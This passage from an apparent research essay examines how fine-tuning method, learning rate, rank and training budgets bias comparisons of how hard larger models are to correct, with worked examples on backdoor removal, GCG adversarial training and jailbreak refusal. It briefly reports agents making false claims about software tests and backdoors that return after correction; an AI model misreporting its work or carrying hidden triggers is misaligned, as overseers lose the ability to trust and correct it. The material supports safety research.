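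If every model is trained using LoRA at the same weak setting, correction is weak at every size, and any size trend must come from something else. The bias is worst when the method changes with size. Suppose a researcher fully fine-tunes the small model but uses LoRA on the large one to save memory, keeping the learning rate the same. If intensity is proportional to the learning rate divided by the best rate for each method, and the small model gets five units, the large one gets half a unit. If each unit halves the behavior, as in the earlier example, two equally correctable models would end with 3 percent and 71 percent of it.

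Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, show how easily the effect of the learning rate can be mistaken for a weakness of LoRA. They trained two matching 400M-parameter models, an encoder (which reads text but doesn't generate it) and a text generator, to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 seeds per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. When they used the same search to choose both methods' rates on the encoder, the gap shrank to within a margin they had fixed in advance. They didn't repeat the search on the text generator, so some of its gap may be real.

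Changing the training data can also make up for a weak setting. At the conventional rates, teaching the LoRA models to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points, enough to close the gap. Teaching them to write a meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help.

### The slow start

LoRA also starts slowly when *B* begins at zero, because changes to *A* matter little until *B* has grown.

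Suppose *A* and *B* are single numbers, starting at 1 and 0, and each step can move each of them by 0.1. In the first step only *B* moves, and their product becomes 0.1. After the second step it is 0.2 × 1.1, or 0.22. The tenth step adds 0.28, almost three times as much as the first, and brings the product to 1.9. In full fine-tuning, equal steps would change the weight by the same amount each time.

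The effective learning rate therefore rises during the run even when the setting is constant. This is why LoRA seems to need an even higher rate in short runs. The four to eight steps that removed Canale's backdoor when the training included its trigger all fall in this slow early phase.

The slow phase may also end sooner in wider models. Thinking Machines estimates how long *A* takes to change substantially by dividing the initial size of its entries by the learning rate. A widely used software package makes that initial size proportional to 1/√*n*. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the estimate is about 330 steps at a width of 896 and 110 at a width of 8,192, the smallest and largest widths in Canale's pilot. The real phase could be much shorter, since Goel found that *A* lined up with the most useful direction within a few steps. But if the slow phase ends first in the wider model, a short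 run at a shared learning rate makes that model look slightly easier to correct.

### Safety training with both methods

Only a few studies have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for safety training at more than one size. In the most useful one for this question, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained assistant models to refuse jailbreak prompts. They used about 4,000 prompts paired with safe answers and, for DPO, unsafe ones as well. The Qwen2.5 models allow a comparison within one family. The table covers the runs that trained only on safety data. The figures in brackets are the share of the original jailbreak success that remained after training.

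| Training | 7B: jailbreak success | 7B: MMLU | 14B: jailbreak success | 14B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 70.4 | 29.6% | 75.5 |
| Supervised, full | 0.05% (0.1%) | 67.2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 45.2 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 7.8% (19%) | 69.5 | 6.1% (21%) | 73.3 |
| DPO, full | 16.0% (40%) | 70.0 | 12.1% (41%) | 68.8 |
| DPO, LoRA | 29.4% (73%) | 70.2 | 17.4% (59%) | 75.3 |

LoRA left more successful jailbreaks than full fine-tuning, but this disadvantage was no greater at 14B than in the smaller model. With supervised training, about a fifth of the jailbreak success remained at both sizes. With DPO, LoRA did relatively better on the larger model. On two other jailbreak tests, supervised LoRA reduced the success rate to about 1 percent at both sizes. These results come from single runs on two models, so they can't rule out a modest trend with size.

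A capability guard would change the comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full supervised training nearly eliminated the jailbreaks, but it lowered MMLU scores by 3 points at 7B and 30 points at 14B, so it would fail Canale's two-point limit at both sizes. Supervised LoRA would pass at 7B and narrowly fail at 14B. Full fine-tuning is therefore a poor baseline for LoRA if it also damages larger models more. Mou and colleagues trained on refusals without ordinary requests, and several of their fully fine-tuned models learned to refuse harmless questions. On ordinary tasks, by contrast, O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning and LoRA eroded general instruction-following by similar amounts.

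Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, which matches the tenfold ratio Thinking Machines found. They also report that the 14B model needed a higher rank than the smaller ones and performed best at rank 16. This is the clearest support in these studies for the worry that a fixed rank disadvantages large models.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about rank. They taught 7B, 8B and 14B reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. At all three sizes, LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their reasoning ability. On the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning of the ranks they tried.

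Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Every answer in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's data began with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Mou and colleagues used 15 kinds of jailbreak and varied answers written by GPT-4, which probably require weight changes in more directions to learn.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory fits this explanation. They analyze a simple linear model that has to learn a new task without losing an old one. If the new task has an effective dimension *d* (the number of directions it uses, weighted by their strength), the share of the error that rank-*r* LoRA leaves is at least

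$$1 - \frac{r}{d}$$

or zero if *r* exceeds *d*. A rank-16 correction for a task with 64 effective dimensions would leave at least 75 percent of the error, while one for a task with a single dimension could remove it all. In this model, a fixed rank produces a size trend only if the correction itself uses more directions in larger models. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also did not match training intensity between the two methods. They used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both, which is close to what the Thinking Machines formula gives for full fine-tuning of the 14B model but only a tenth of what it gives for LoRA. They ran LoRA for 10 epochs and full fine-tuning for 5, but this makes up for only part of the difference. Some of LoRA's advantage in preserving reasoning may therefore come from less intense training. The paper also shows results after each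 epoch, so readers can compare LoRA with less-trained versions of the fully fine-tuned models. The LoRA batches also appear to have held four examples for the 7B and 8B models and eight for the 14B model, which would give the largest model half as many steps.

The trade-off was poor in one smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that this is because following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning and is easier to disturb. Size could be another cause, but that would mean LoRA is worse for small models, which is the opposite of the original worry.

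They also found that on the 14B model, adapting only the middle layers (17 to 32 of 48) worked about as well as adapting all of them on two reasoning tests and only slightly worse on two coding tests. Adapting only early or late layers worked less well. A researcher who adapts a fixed set of layers should therefore choose them by relative depth, since layers 17 to 32 are early ones in an 80-layer model.

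### When the behavior sits in frozen weights

Full fine-tuning can overwrite the weights that produce a behavior, whereas LoRA leaves them in place and adds something on top. The layer computes with the sum, so the addition can still cancel the behavior. If planting changed a weight matrix by *P*, the correction removes that change exactly when

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = -P$$

This is possible only if *P* has rank *r* or less. Canale planted the backdoor with LoRA, so a second correction of the same rank, applied to the same matrices, could in principle cancel it completely. Too low a rank is therefore a poor explanation for why the backdoors survived training without the trigger. The Llama team planted theirs by full fine-tuning, which can change a matrix in many more directions than their rank-64 correction could reverse.

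Exact cancellation may not be necessary. In Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, the correction instead strengthens the right answer until it outweighs the backdoor's. They studied text classifiers with planted triggers, corrected on data without the triggers, and blame LoRA's failures on weak and badly aimed corrections more than on low rank. For a simplified classifier with a single layer, they prove that the right answer wins once the trained correction is multiplied by more than

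$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}-\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

Here *ρ*<sub>bd</sub> measures how strongly the frozen weights favor the backdoor's answer when the trigger is present. *ρ*<sub>cl</sub> measures how strongly the correction favors the right answer on normal text, and *ρ*<sub>tr</sub> measures how much the trigger can disturb that effect. The two *σ* values are the largest factors by which the frozen weights and the correction can stretch any input. If *ρ*<sub>bd</sub> is 0.5, the difference in the denominator is 0.25, and *σ* is 10 times as large for the frozen weights as for the correction, the multiplier has to exceed 20.

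Luong and Chen found that standard LoRA corrections were much weaker than the frozen weights in every layer. One reason is that the poisoned models had little left to learn. A BERT classifier, for example, was already 86 percent accurate on one new task before any fine-tuning. The same problem limits corrections that train a backdoored assistant on normal answers.

A higher learning rate, a larger *α* or more steps would each strengthen a LoRA correction, so weak correction isn't a fixed property of LoRA. Luong and Chen's remedy scales up the correction after training and makes it rely less on the frozen weights and overlap less with them. These changes substantially reduced the backdoors' success. If their explanation is right, correction would be weaker in larger models if *σ*<sub>pre</sub>/*σ*<sub>Δ</sub> rose with model size under a shared recipe, but they didn't test whether it does.

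The direction of the correction matters as well as its strength. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, the reverse of the pattern in *NormTune*. But most of LoRA's changes were in directions that the original weights barely used, and they credit this with protecting the models' other abilities. Such changes could also leave the directions a backdoor uses untouched. The correction would then outweigh the backdoor without removing it, and further training might bring it back. Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent this, because some of the backdoors that returned in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* had disappeared under full fine-tuning.

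One could test this directly by planting the same backdoor in small and large models with full fine-tuning, then correcting separate copies with full fine-tuning, rank-16 LoRA and rank-64 LoRA, choosing the learning rate for each by the same search. If LoRA needs 1.5 times as many examples as full fine-tuning at every size, it makes correction harder but doesn't create a trend with model size. If the ratio grows from 1.5 in the small model to 4 in the large one, LoRA is contributing to the larger model's apparent resistance to correction, and the rank-64 runs would show whether a higher rank helps.

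## Whether fixed step and data budgets favor some sizes

After choosing a method and a learning rate, a researcher still has to decide how long to train each model. The amount of training can be measured in examples, tokens, steps, epochs or compute, and making one of these equal across model sizes usually makes others unequal.

### Ways to count training

Two formulas connect the units. For a model with *N* parameters,

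$$\text{steps}=\frac{\text{examples}\times\text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}},\qquad \text{compute}\approx 6N\times\text{tokens}$$

Suppose a researcher corrects a 1B model with batches of 32 examples and a 10B model with batches of 8 because larger batches don't fit in memory. All the examples are equally long, and each model trains on them once.

| What the researcher holds equal | 1B model | 10B model | Compute for the 10B model |
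|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 3,200 examples, 100 steps | 3,200 examples, 400 steps | 10 times as much |
| Steps | 3,200 examples, 100 steps | 800 examples, 100 steps | 2.5 times as much |
| Compute | 3,200 examples, 100 steps | 320 examples, 40 steps | The same |

Equal compute especially disadvantages large models because it gives them fewer training examples. If Canale had matched compute in the Qwen2.5 pilot, giving the 0.5B model 4,096 examples would have limited the 72B model to 28, less than one batch.

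Batch size affects training intensity even when the amount of data is equal. O'Neill and colleagues trained each model once on 5,000 examples, which takes 625 steps with batches of 8 but only about 78 with batches of 64. Models trained with smaller batches reached a lower loss. The best learning rate hardly changed with batch size, so a researcher who shrinks the batch for the largest model and keeps the same rate will probably train that model more intensively. Adding up the gradients from several small batches before each update avoids this, because it keeps the effective batch size the same.

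Datasets with the same number of examples can also differ greatly in tokens. Across O'Neill and colleagues' four datasets, the average number of answer tokens per example varied about twentyfold. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, can widen the gap further. A thousand 20-token answers total 20,000 tokens, while a thousand answers of 2,000 tokens each, including reasoning, total two million. Ignoring prompts, training on the second dataset takes about a hundred times the compute but the same number of steps. If the loss is an average over all tokens and the conclusion takes up 20 of them, the conclusion gets only 1 percent of the weight. The extra compute may therefore do little to correct the conclusion, unless the reasoning itself teaches the right behavior.

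Training every model on the same number of examples can bias a size comparison when each model supplies its own training answers, as in Canale's backdoor runs. If larger models write longer answers, they train on more tokens. Comparisons across model families are harder still, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

### Adversarial training of Pythia classifiers

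*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of two units leading to opposite conclusions. The researchers turned Pythia models into text classifiers with 7.6M to 11.6B parameters and tested how easily an attacker could make them give wrong answers. The tasks included telling spam from ordinary email, judging whether a film review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched.

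Their main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. At each iteration it uses the model's gradients to pick promising single-token changes, tries 128 of them, and keeps the best. The added tokens usually look like gibberish, but they can change the classifier's answer. The attack success rate is the share of texts that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

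In each round of training against the attack, the program attacks 200 training texts, adds them to a growing pool, and trains the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text. Attacked texts make up 200 of the 1,000 in the first round and 800 from the fourth round on.

The training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more total compute because each round took much more.

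Most of that compute probably went into finding attacks. Even an eight-iteration search tests about 200,000 candidate texts per round (200 × 8 × 128), and the model then trains on only 1,000 examples. A correction that starts from a ready-made dataset needs no search, so its compute could grow with model size at a different rate.

Part of the large models' advantage may also come from starting out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that when larger models were more robust before adversarial training, they kept that lead but didn't extend it. The lead alone would let them reach a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, much as low starting rates helped the large models in Canale's truthfulness test. How much this explains depends on the task, since larger models didn't always start out more robust. On the spam task, the 6.7B classifier was easier to attack than the 124M one before adversarial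 training.

### The same runs in compute and in examples

Canale's Pythia reanalysis draws on these experiments and used eight model sizes from 7.6M to 2.6B parameters, about a 340-fold range. The main analysis covers the spam task, with two runs per size. All 16 runs met the target of an attack success rate of at most 10 percent, with the same confirmation rule as in the pilot and a two-point limit on lost accuracy.

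Over the whole range, the exponents of 0.60 for compute and −0.42 for examples give

$$340^{0.60}\approx 33,\qquad 340^{-0.42}\approx\frac{1}{12}$$

| Unit | Exponent | Largest model compared with smallest | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.60 | 33 times as much | 12 to 94 times |
| Examples | −0.42 | One twelfth as many | 1/21 to 1/6 |
| Share of pretraining compute | −0.40 | One tenth as large | 1/29 to 1/4 |

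The largest model took about 33 times more compute and about 12 times fewer examples to correct. Canale uses the third row to decide whether scaling helps. Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute is proportional to size. Correction took about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute in the smallest model and 0.03 percent in the largest. The first row matters most when hardware is limited, and the second when experts are paid to write the corrective examples.

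The compute exponent was also below 1 on the other three tasks Canale analyzed, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for comparing word lengths, though the last estimate was too uncertain to classify. On the spam task, the exponent was 0.58 with a target of 5 percent and 0.47 with a target of 20 percent.

### Sixty rounds for the smallest model, five for the largest

However, the training schedule changed with size. According to the appendices to the preprint *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the team wanted to spend similar compute on every model. They gave 1B models eight rounds and adjusted the number in inverse proportion to size, with a maximum of 60 rounds for the smallest models and a minimum of 5 for the largest.

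Those limits did not equalize compute. If compute per round is proportional to model size, sixty rounds on the 7.6M-parameter model still take less than a hundredth of the compute of five rounds on the 11.6B model. The number of examples also differed, with 60,000 for the smaller model and 5,000 for the larger. Attack success after the last round would therefore be hard to interpret on its own, but the team plotted results throughout training, which allows comparisons at equal rounds or equal compute.

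Even a single round wasn't the same treatment at every size. The attacks used in training grew from 8 to 64 iterations over the course of a run, however long the run was:

$$k = 8 + 56\,\frac{r}{R}$$

where *k* is the number of iterations, *r* the current round and *R* the total number of rounds. By round 5, the largest model was training against 64-iteration attacks, and the smallest against attacks of only about 13. Canale's reanalysis tested every model with 128 iterations, so the small models spent many rounds practicing on attacks much weaker than the test.

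Canale thinks this probably inflated the amount of training the small models needed and made the compute exponent too low. Suppose the schedule doubled the number of examples the smallest model needed, and that this effect shrank steadily to nothing at the largest size. Removing it would change the example exponent from −0.42 to about −0.30. The inflation would have to be about twelvefold to erase the large models' advantage in examples. It seems unlikely that the schedule had that large an effect, though nobody has rerun the experiment with a common schedule.

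The four smallest models shared a schedule of 60 rounds, and their compute exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. At the ends of that interval, the largest of the four, 16 times the size of the smallest, would have needed about a third as much compute as the smallest or eleven times as much. If the changing schedule had pulled the full estimate down, one might expect the exponent for these four models to be higher than the full estimate. It is lower, but the interval is too wide to confirm or rule out the bias.

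### Curves that cross after the cutoff

Many experiments stop every run after the same number of steps and report how much of the behavior remains. This can rank the model sizes in the wrong order. In the invented example below, the small model loses most of the behavior quickly, but training never removes the last 12 percent. The large model improves more slowly but keeps improving.

| Steps | What remains in the small model | What remains in the large model |
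|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 21% | 42% |
| 200 | 13% | 18% |
| 300 | 12% | 7% |
| 400 | 12% | 3% |

If the researcher stops at 100 steps, the large model still shows the behavior 42 percent of the time and the small model 21 percent, so the large model looks resistant. But the curves cross at about step 240, and the large model reaches a target of 10 percent after about 266 steps, while the small one never does. The difference at 100 steps looks like a clear result even though both runs are censored, meaning that they ended before reaching the target.

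Training curves crossed in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Larger batches and longer contexts each gave slower progress at first but better results in the end. These runs taught models to solve problems rather than removing a behavior, but they show how an early cutoff can favor the wrong setting.

A longer run doesn't fully solve the problem, because a behavior can return after disappearing, as some of the backdoors in the Llama replication did. Canale's second check detects a brief dip but not a later return.

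### Using runs that never reached the target

Dropping censored runs from an average, or counting them at the data limit, makes a model look easier to correct than it is. Suppose three runs on one model need 200 examples, 400 examples, and more than the 1,000 available. Dropping the third run gives an average of 300, and counting it as 1,000 gives 533. If it would have taken 5,000, the true average is 1,867.

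Canale instead uses interval-censored fitting, which treats each burden as a range: between two checks if the run met the target, and anywhere above the last check if it didn't. The method assumes that burdens scatter around a straight line on a logarithmic chart:

$$\ln B = a + \alpha\ln N + \varepsilon$$

where *ε* is random variation with a bell-shaped distribution. For any candidate line, one can calculate how probable it was that each run's burden would fall in its known range. The fitted line is the one that makes the whole set of ranges most probable.

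Suppose, for example, that burdens typically vary by a factor of about 1.8, which is close to the scatter in Canale's Pythia analysis. If one line predicts 200 examples for a model, the chance of a burden between 128 and 256 is about 44 percent. If a second line predicts 1,000, the chance is about 1 percent, so a run in that range is strong evidence against the second line. A run censored at 4,096 has a 93 percent chance under a prediction of 10,000 and is practically impossible under a prediction of 200.

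When most runs are censored, very different slopes fit about equally well under this method, which is why Canale gave no exponent for removing the backdoor without its trigger. The method also assumes that every run would eventually reach the target, so it would treat the small model in the invented example as slow even though that model would never get there.

Wide gaps between checks can also hide a trend. With the trigger in the training data, all five of Canale's models lost their backdoors somewhere between 128 and 256 examples, so the number of examples they needed could differ by almost a factor of two. From 0.5B to 14B parameters, a twofold difference corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.2. The results therefore can't rule out a trend of nearly that strength in either direction, even before allowing for chance. Checking every 16 examples in that range would have narrowed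 this margin considerably.

### Fresh examples and repeated ones

If larger models gained more from additional data, a small fixed dataset would put them at a disadvantage. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, training each for one epoch on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples. Tripling the data lowered the loss by about 20 percent on one business task and about 8 percent on another, and the reductions were nearly the same at all three sizes.

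The return on extra examples depended on the task and hardly at all on model size. If corrections behave the same way, a larger data budget would improve every model by a similar proportion and wouldn't change how the sizes compare. However, the range of sizes is narrow, and loss on a business task is only a rough proxy for an unwanted behavior. Extra data also seemed to help larger models more in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*.

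Repeating the same examples is a poor substitute for new ones. O'Neill and colleagues trained for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. Loss on held-out text was lowest at about two epochs, and by eight it had risen by 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks. When they spread the same amount of training over 10,000 different examples instead of 5,000, the loss was lower in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average.

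When training data was repeated, the 1.7B model reached its lowest loss early and then got worse faster than the 8B models did. A fixed budget of, say, five epochs could therefore train a small model well past its lowest loss but a larger one only slightly past it.

How this would affect a correction is less clear, because AI graders rated the answers after eight epochs as good as or better than earlier ones, even though the loss had risen. However, general ability to follow instructions often suffered. In one fully fine-tuned 8B model, the share of test prompts it followed correctly fell from 73 percent after two epochs to 34 percent after eight. Extra epochs might therefore keep reducing an unwanted behavior while also reducing the ability that the capability guard protects. If small models lose that ability sooner, they will fail the guard more often, and training all sizes for the same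 number of epochs will make the small ones look harder to correct.

Repeating data does less harm in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that performance on mathematics problems depended mainly on the total amount of training, not on the number of distinct problems. This is probably because the model writes new answers each time it sees a problem, so a repeated problem still produces new training data.

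### When the behavior rarely appears in training

Because the model writes its own training answers, equal numbers of attempts can contain very different amounts of the behavior the researcher wants to remove.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only if the model produces it. In 1,000 attempts, a behavior that appears in 10 percent of answers will turn up about 100 times, while one that appears in 0.1 percent will turn up about once. Training on other answers can still reduce the behavior indirectly, but how much depends on how well the training generalizes. The problem also gets worse as the correction succeeds, because there are fewer failures left to penalize.

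Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model, DistilGPT2, completing the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it quickly at first and then made little further progress. Their method trains a second model to find low-scoring completions, then makes the first model less likely to produce them. With the same total number of samples, it reached a much lower probability of offensive completions than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and nearly the same average score.

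Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the opposite case, in which the model has to learn a rare good action. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle where a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and the model has to give up on the key and use a hammer. When switching was rare in the original training data, most runs learned to switch in either all nine test puzzles or none.

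The best predictor of success was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. (A group is a set of attempts at the same problem, which the algorithm scores against one another.) One in ten runs succeeded with 10 such groups, half with about 35, and nine in ten with 80. The total number of attempts was a much worse predictor. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts each, but only one of ten did when they had 256.

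Group size doesn't always matter this much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that changing it from 8 to 32 made almost no difference when the total batch was held constant. Both results can be true if the models in that study already succeeded often enough for most groups to be informative.

As noted for *Sleeper Agents*, removing a behavior requires groups that contain both good and bad answers. If each answer shows the behavior with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* answers is mixed is

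$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

Canale's pilot used supervised training, but its starting rates show how much this could vary with model size. The table assumes groups of eight and the same rate on every question.

| Behavior | Model | Starting rate | Groups with both good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Smallest | 53% | 99% |
| False answers | Largest | 12% | 64% |
| Agreeing with the user | Smallest | 61% | 98% |
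| Agreeing with the user | Largest | 96% | 28% |

The large model would get less useful training from the same number of attempts in both cases, because the behavior is rare in one and almost universal in the other. Real questions differ in difficulty, so some groups would be all good or all bad even when the overall rate is moderate, and the true percentages would be lower.

Other effects of size may work in the opposite direction. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, larger models learned more from the same number of samples and from the same compute, though the advantage shrank as models grew. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a large mixture-of-experts model (which uses only some of its weights for each token) outperformed an 8B model while using a sixth of the training compute. Both studies measured how well models learn skills.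 Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied size from 1.3M to 85M parameters and found that it changed how many successful groups a model needed, so giving models the same number of useful groups may not train them equally. Nobody seems to have measured how these effects combine when larger language models unlearn a bad behavior.

Researchers can make a rare behavior appear more often during training. *MiRL* (2026) describes a method for correcting AI agents that use a computer's command line. Training starts from points in earlier tasks where an agent went wrong, so the model repeatedly encounters the situations that led to misbehavior. At most of these points the misbehavior is neither rare nor certain, so the algorithm has both good and bad responses to compare. In new situations of the same kind, all four tested misbehaviors became less common, but false claims about software tests fell only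 from 26.7 to 22.5 percent according to one AI judge and from 29.8 to 28.4 percent according to another.

To compare sizes, a researcher could choose starting points separately for each model so that the behavior initially appears in, say, 30 percent of attempts at every size. The rates would drift apart during training, so it would also help to report how many mixed groups each model received. Matching that number exactly would be a mistake, because a model that loses the behavior quickly produces few mixed groups and would need many extra attempts to catch up.
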